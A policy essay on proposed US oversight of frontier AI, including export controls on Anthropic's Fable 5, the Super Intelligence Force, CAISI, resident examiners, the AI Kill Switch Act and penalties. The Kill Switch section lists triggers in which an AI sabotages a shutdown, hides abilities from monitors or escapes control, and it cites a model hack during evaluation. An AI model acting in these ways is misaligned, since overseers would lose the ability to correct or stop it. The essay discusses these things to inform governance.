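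Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

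The framework excludes open models, which is a serious weakness. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is most valuable for these models. The framework could have included voluntary testing of them without restricting publication.

Secrecy also makes the framework less useful as a voluntary system. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies left out of the briefings may not take part because they know too little about it. Smaller developers cannot plan a launch around a review if they don't know its conditions.

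### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though other reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

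In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the accord into practice. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock, which would run out in about mid-February, and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). If rival developers feared that agreeing on common standards would break antitrust law, the president could offer them protection under the Defense Production Act.

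At a meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

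The companies will apparently hire auditors before they have settled the audit standards. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that they also face no penalty for missing a deadline. Still, they have good reason to cooperate after June. Anthropic has the strongest reason, because Lutnick's letter lets the department bring back the licence requirement.

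### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department treated giving a foreigner access to Anthropic's Fable 5 as an export, even though the model's weights never left Anthropic's servers. When someone in Paris asked the model a question, the company sent back only the answer.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Both apply only to exports or similar transfers.

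To cover a foreign national inside the United States, the department must rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to such a person as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule applies only if letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the weights, source code or design. In 2016 the department said that merely having potential access to technology was not a release.

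The department's own earlier opinions also count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies have relied on that advice since. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence covers only the countries it names, but the letter applied to Canadians as well as Russians.

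The department's best reply is that foreign users could copy much of the model by distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

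Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would suit a case where a model helped a foreign user with a weapon. It fits the June letter badly, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help develop.

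The department's position therefore looks weak, at least as applied to ordinary users, though it is much stronger for employees with access to the model weights. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the question. Anthropic complied with the order despite disagreeing with it. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with the government would have been awkward to explain to investors.

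### Speed and leverage

The June letter worked far faster than any procedure in the bills before Congress would. That speed would be extremely valuable if attackers were already exploiting a serious weakness. Comparing the letter with S. 5616 shows what the government gave up to act so quickly.

| | S. 5616 | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Up to 90 days for a review | About 90 minutes to comply |
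| Standard | A written rubric on CBRN and cyber risks | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published test |
| Reasons | The office must explain a refusal | No specific details |
| Who loses access | Everyone | Foreign nationals in law, everyone in practice |
| Way back | A second review or an appeal to the Secretary | A licence application or negotiation |

The department's leverage mattered more than the letter's legal reach. The department had power only over foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A company that had checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The letter also affected work inside Anthropic, something S. 5616 arguably could not have done.

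Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the route in the June order (S&P Global (2026)). His statement makes it hard to call the system voluntary.

A rough calculation suggests how costly a mistaken suspension could be. Suppose Fable 5 would have brought its users an extra $10 billion a year. Losing it for 18 days would then cost them:

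$10 billion × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $490 million

To be worth that, the suspension would have had to cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by about five percentage points. A cut that large is conceivable if the weakness unlocked most of a model's hacking ability, but very unlikely if it revealed only what weaker models could already find. Officials may have had evidence that they did not share.

### Secrecy, notice and equal treatment

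The administration says it acted on its own assessment of the danger. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said CAISI was responsible for assessing models. An "is informed" letter did not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

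Part of this defence is reasonable. Officials cannot publish a way round a model's safeguards while the weakness still exists, and a long consultation would give attackers time to use it. But they could have told Anthropic what worried them, let it respond, and briefed members of Congress in secret.

On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic House members sent a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether other models had the same ability. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 statute, and offered a classified meeting if necessary. Any fair procedure should answer these basic questions, and officials ought to have settled them before sending the department's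 letter.

Unequal treatment is harder to judge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The government then gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request, and rival models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. This is consistent with retaliation, but the White House also delayed OpenAI, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks, which a government trying to punish the company would have had little reason to do. The public evidence does not settle whether the government retaliated, and officials have no published standard they can cite to rebut the suspicion.

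The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order, the June letter, OpenAI's delay and the secret framework amount to licensing. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model while a favoured rival released its own. The think tank, which often opposes Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

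The charge is largely right about the few companies at the frontier, which can no longer safely ignore a request from the White House. It is less accurate for developers of open or less advanced models, who seem to face no review at all. A real licensing law would at least make their legal position clear.

Anthropic's position is close to the think tank's. In its June statement, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that the order met none of these conditions. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass.

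Officials could fix some of these faults without waiting for Congress. They could publish the unclassified framework and test rival models the same way before restricting one of them. Unless an attack were under way, they could give a company the evidence and a few days to reply. Mayer Brown notes that the department could also publish a temporary export control on every model with certain technical features. That would treat developers more equally, but it would still rest on the doubtful claim that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

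## Choosing the overseer, its emergency powers and its penalties

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June, but the senators' April 2024 framework had left open who should hold such powers. The text that AGORA reproduces offers four options:

1. a new interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies
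2. the Commerce Department, through its export control bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
3. the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories
4. a new agency

Whichever Congress chose, the framework wanted AI scientists working alongside weapons specialists, some of them on loan from other agencies.

### Comparing the four homes

An interagency body would have expertise and access to secrets from the start, because its member agencies would bring them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), one such body, also has long experience of approving deals with conditions, an approach that would suit an AI model that is safe enough for only some users. But a full CFIUS case can take 45 days for review, 45 for investigation and 15 for the president's decision, and any member can slow it down.

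The Department of Energy is best at keeping secrets. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, and several also study dangerous biology. It knows less about commercial software. Its laboratories also use the leading developers' models, so it would be regulating its own suppliers.

A new agency could have members from both parties, fixed terms and its own income. But it could be slow to open, and its leaders could be exposed to dismissal by the president, as happened with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it took over staff from other regulators. Congress had also protected its director from dismissal, but in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will.

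The Commerce Department already tests models through CAISI and can impose export controls within hours. Its main drawback as an overseer is that it must also promote American business. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over the same conflict, because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

| Home | Expertise | Access to secrets | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
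| Interagency body | Broad, but borrowed | Good | Slow | Low |
| Commerce | Good on AI, thin on weapons | Moderate | Fast | Low |
| Energy | Strong on nuclear weapons, good on biology | Very good | Moderate | Low |
| New agency | None until it hires | None at first | Slow to start | Potentially high |

Some lawmakers still want a new body. Barrett reported that the Sanders and Casar bill would create a department, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new agency. But S. 5616 would make Commerce the overseer, and Hashim and colleagues note that FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI would all put a new regulator there. The likely reason is that Commerce already has the testers and a working relationship with the developers.

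S. 5616 also included part of the interagency option. Commerce would have led, but eight bodies, including Energy, Health and Human Services and the National Security Agency, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. This seems the best available compromise, provided the people on loan are good and their agencies don't call them back in a crisis.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

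CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). It cannot require developers to submit a model or block its release. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the bills still use the old name.

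CAISI has only roughly $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress gave it $10 million of the $1.85 billion appropriated for NIST, according to a House letter published by ARI (2026). The rest comes from a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that even a limited centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), but the administration's next budget proposed cutting NIST.

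CAISI's leadership is also unsettled. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

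Closer ties to the White House could help officials act quickly on a worrying result. They also make it easier for a politically connected company to get a result softened, and outsiders could not tell without published research.

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, more than five times CAISI's budget. Like CAISI, it is part of an ordinary government department and relies on developers' cooperation. But it publishes many of its results, including the cyber tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, so companies, critics and other governments can check its reasoning. The comparison suggests that money and the freedom to publish matter at least as much as the choice of department. However, no law guarantees that freedom, and a British minister who disliked a result could probably delay its publication.

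### Fifty million dollars and fifty specialists

S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its review office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, in addition to ordinary civil servants. The special posts mattered because federal pay is far below what AI companies offer.

The U.S. Senate text gave Commerce 180 days to set up the office, but the customer-checking standard, the testing standard, the official test, the scoring rubric and the regulations were all due within a year of the bill becoming law. If Commerce had used all 180 days, the new staff would have had about six months to write these documents, perhaps without a confirmed leader.

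The reviews themselves look more manageable. Suppose five developers each released four covered models a year, and the office reviewed every one for the full 90 days. The number under review at any time would be:

20 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 5

An overseer with fifty specialists could assign ten to each review, but only if none of them worked on chip sellers, cloud companies or the register of data centres. The specialists would also have to cover AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, so a review might have two or three biologists.

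Funding is a bigger problem. The bill did not make the $50 million an annual sum, and at IFP's figure for running a limited CAISI, it would have lasted less than two years. The bill also only authorised the spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. Fees on large developers would be more reliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

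The special hiring power would also have let the Under Secretary dismiss those 50 people without the usual civil service protections. This would have made it easy to remove a biologist who refused to approve a favoured company's model.

### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, dated 17 November 2026, proposes stationing federal examiners permanently at the companies developing the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while a model was still in development. They would oversee only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. The draft SAFE AI Act proposes similar embedded evaluators.

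The examiners would judge each company against the framework's hazard scale, which draws on laboratory biosafety levels and the Energy Department's nuclear categories. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the scale's levels and the safeguards each one requires.

Both of those scales work because people know the hazard before they start. The Department of Energy can classify a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, and a laboratory knows which viruses it handles. Nobody knows exactly what an AI model can do until its developer has trained it, and new ways of using the model can make it more dangerous afterwards. Officials could address this by giving each model a provisional level, based on its training compute and its predecessor's test results, and revising the level after testing. A binding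 AI scale would also go further than biosafety levels, which are guidance rather than law for many laboratories.

The comparison with nuclear plants is imperfect for a similar reason. The NRC's resident inspectors check a plant against a detailed licence and well-understood physics, but an AI examiner would have neither. Even with those advantages, inspectors can miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid. The NRC had earlier let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

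Banks are a closer match to AI developers, because they change their products constantly and their examiners have to use judgement. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is therefore a useful warning. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had plenty of access and had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses, but they did not force it to act in time. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed.

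The November framework gives examiners access but does not specify whether they could halt a training run or a release, or which agency would employ them. Congress would need to settle both points. An examiner who finds a test system wrongly connected to the internet should be able to stop the test that day and should have to report the connection to a superior outside the company.

Resident examiners would be fairly cheap because there are so few frontier developers. Placing twelve at each of six companies would take 72 people. At $400,000 each for pay and support, they would cost about $29 million a year. That is nearly twice CAISI's present budget but very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

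The more serious worry is capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. An examiner who spends years among friendly engineers, some earning ten times as much, may start to think like them or hope for a job at the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector stays at one plant, and American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they examined. AI examiners should face both rules, probably with a longer wait.

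ARI's *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with government examiners and adding private verifiers only once a market exists that can resist capture. This is better than FRONTIER's approach, which would rely on private verification organizations before anyone knows whether enough good ones exist.

### Senator Cantwell's principles

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October. Under them, NIST would write enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with special standards for open models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets these standards. The other principles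 cover public disclosure, partnerships with industry on cyber defence, protections for children and workers, and common international standards.

Senator Maria Cantwell's most useful contribution is a way of dividing the testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports a committee aide's view that biological and nuclear tests might need national security experts, while outside testers might be well suited to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. This division would keep secrets with people who can already protect them and free the government's few specialists for work that nobody else can do.

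The principles leave enforcement open, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. NIST has little experience of imposing penalties, and companies share information with it partly because it is not a regulator. It could write the standards while another part of the Commerce Department enforced them. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework will help only if it overrides state rules.

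Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so her position has hardened considerably. Her position may soon matter more, because Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which could make her the committee's chair.

### The power to shut a model down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. bill H.R. 9917, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead of the Department of Commerce. Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence.

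The bill initially covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them through hosted services. CISA would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut down the whole system.

The Secretary could issue an order after deciding that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

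- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody had given it

An emergency order would have to be proportionate. Officials could require a company to slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. If hospitals relied on the model, these measures would be much safer than an abrupt shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records as evidence, and officials would check that it had complied.

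Supporters point out that no law now guarantees that a company can turn off its own system, which is a fair argument for the first half of the bill. The triggers for the second half are less satisfactory because they mostly cover loss of control. If a terrorist persuaded a model to help with a pathogen, officials might have no clear power to act until at least ten people had died. A foreign spy's theft of model weights is not a trigger.

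A company could also argue that the exception for testing covers the Hugging Face hack, the incident behind much of the bill's support. OpenAI described the hack as happening during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which a model has left once it reaches the internet, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress should say that the exception ends when a model affects an outside system.

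CISA may also struggle with the work. When the administration proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. CISA knows how to handle cyber emergencies but would probably need CAISI to tell it whether a model was dangerous.

A shutdown order cannot recall model weights that have spread. If 1,000 people hold copies and officials get 990 of them deleted, anyone with one of the remaining ten can distribute it again. An order to American hosting companies would stop only casual users. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the "AI Kill Switch" bill, has argued that it is urgent by citing hacks by closed-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)), and a switch makes most sense for those models. But turning off even a closed-weight model does not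 erase the instructions or exploits it has already produced.

### Fines, prison and lawsuits

Daily fines are simple, but they have to be large compared with what a company earns by disobeying. Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. The maximum fine under S. 5616, $1 million a day, would take less than 4% of that. The Kill Switch Act's maximum for defying a shutdown order, $20 million a day, would take about 73%. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill set $1 million a day as a minimum, so officials could have raised the fine to suit the company.

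Daily fines work particularly badly for open-weight releases. S. 5616 did not make clear whether publishing a prohibited model was one violation or a new one every day. If it was one violation, a developer might have owed only $1 million for releasing weights that nobody could take back.

The bill's prison term of up to ten years would have been a stronger deterrent, because executives cannot pass it on to shareholders. The bill sensibly limited it to knowing violations, since risking prison for honest mistakes would drive good people out of safety work. But the prison term did not cover an executive who hid a bad test result to avoid a prohibition. Federal law already makes lying to officials a crime, usually with a maximum sentence of five years, and a new law could usefully raise that maximum for concealing evidence of a mass-casualty danger.

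Civil liability lets victims sue even if officials have done nothing. It also compensates them, unlike a fine paid to the Treasury. But cases take years, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

Nuclear liability law offers a partial answer to the last problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant owners must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each of them a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, and $16 billion is about 1% of the $1.42 trillion loss in the earlier break-even example.

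*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes added liability for defence contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs. It argues that legal protections designed for makers of traditional weapons can now shield AI companies when their models fail.

Fines and prison are better suited to enforcing a specific order, while liability is better suited to dealing with harm that no official foresaw. A law on misuse needs both, but prevention would still depend mainly on officials finding the danger early.

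### Guarding against abuse by the overseer

An office that can shut down a company's main product can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. LawAI faulted the June export controls because the company received no due process. In August, senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were making decisions about models, and under what legal authority. Their letter named seven bodies that might be involved (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). If senators can't tell who is in charge, companies and voters have little chance of holding anyone responsible.

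S. 5616 and the Kill Switch Act both include protections, but each leaves gaps.

| Safeguard | S. 5616 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation to the developer | None required for the developer |
| Appeal inside government | To the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days | To the Secretary of Homeland Security, who has five days |
| Court review | None mentioned | Federal appeals court, on a petition filed within 60 days |
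| Report to Congress | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes | A report on each order |
| Expiry | None | None |

A developer could probably have challenged a refusal under S. 5616 through the general law on agency decisions, but an explicit right would have been quicker to use. The Kill Switch Act gives that right, though an order stays in force during the internal appeal and the Secretary can reject an appeal by not answering it. The bill also sets no deadline for the court. Orders under the July FRONTIER Act lapse after 45 or 90 days unless officials renew them. The same rule would improve both S. 5616 and the Kill Switch Act, because it puts the burden on officials to justify continuing a restriction.

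Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of it is necessary. The Kill Switch Act reasonably exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. But officials have also kept ordinary procedures secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the White House's testing framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Rules on who decides, how long a decision takes and how to appeal would not help a terrorist, so officials should publish them. They could also release a summary of the technical evidence once the developer has fixed the weakness.

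Congress also needs someone to watch for capture. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether the private auditors are independent. Those reports should also cover the overseer, including how many of its staff left for companies they had examined and whether the White House had intervened in a test.

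The government currently lacks the staff for all this, as critics say. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that rebuilding expertise has to start now. Waiting for staff before passing a law would probably fail, because few specialists will join an office that has no powers and an uncertain budget. Congress could instead pay for examiners and testers immediately and delay the power to block releases until the overseer had enough of them. Until then, the overseer would have only a short, court-supervised emergency power.
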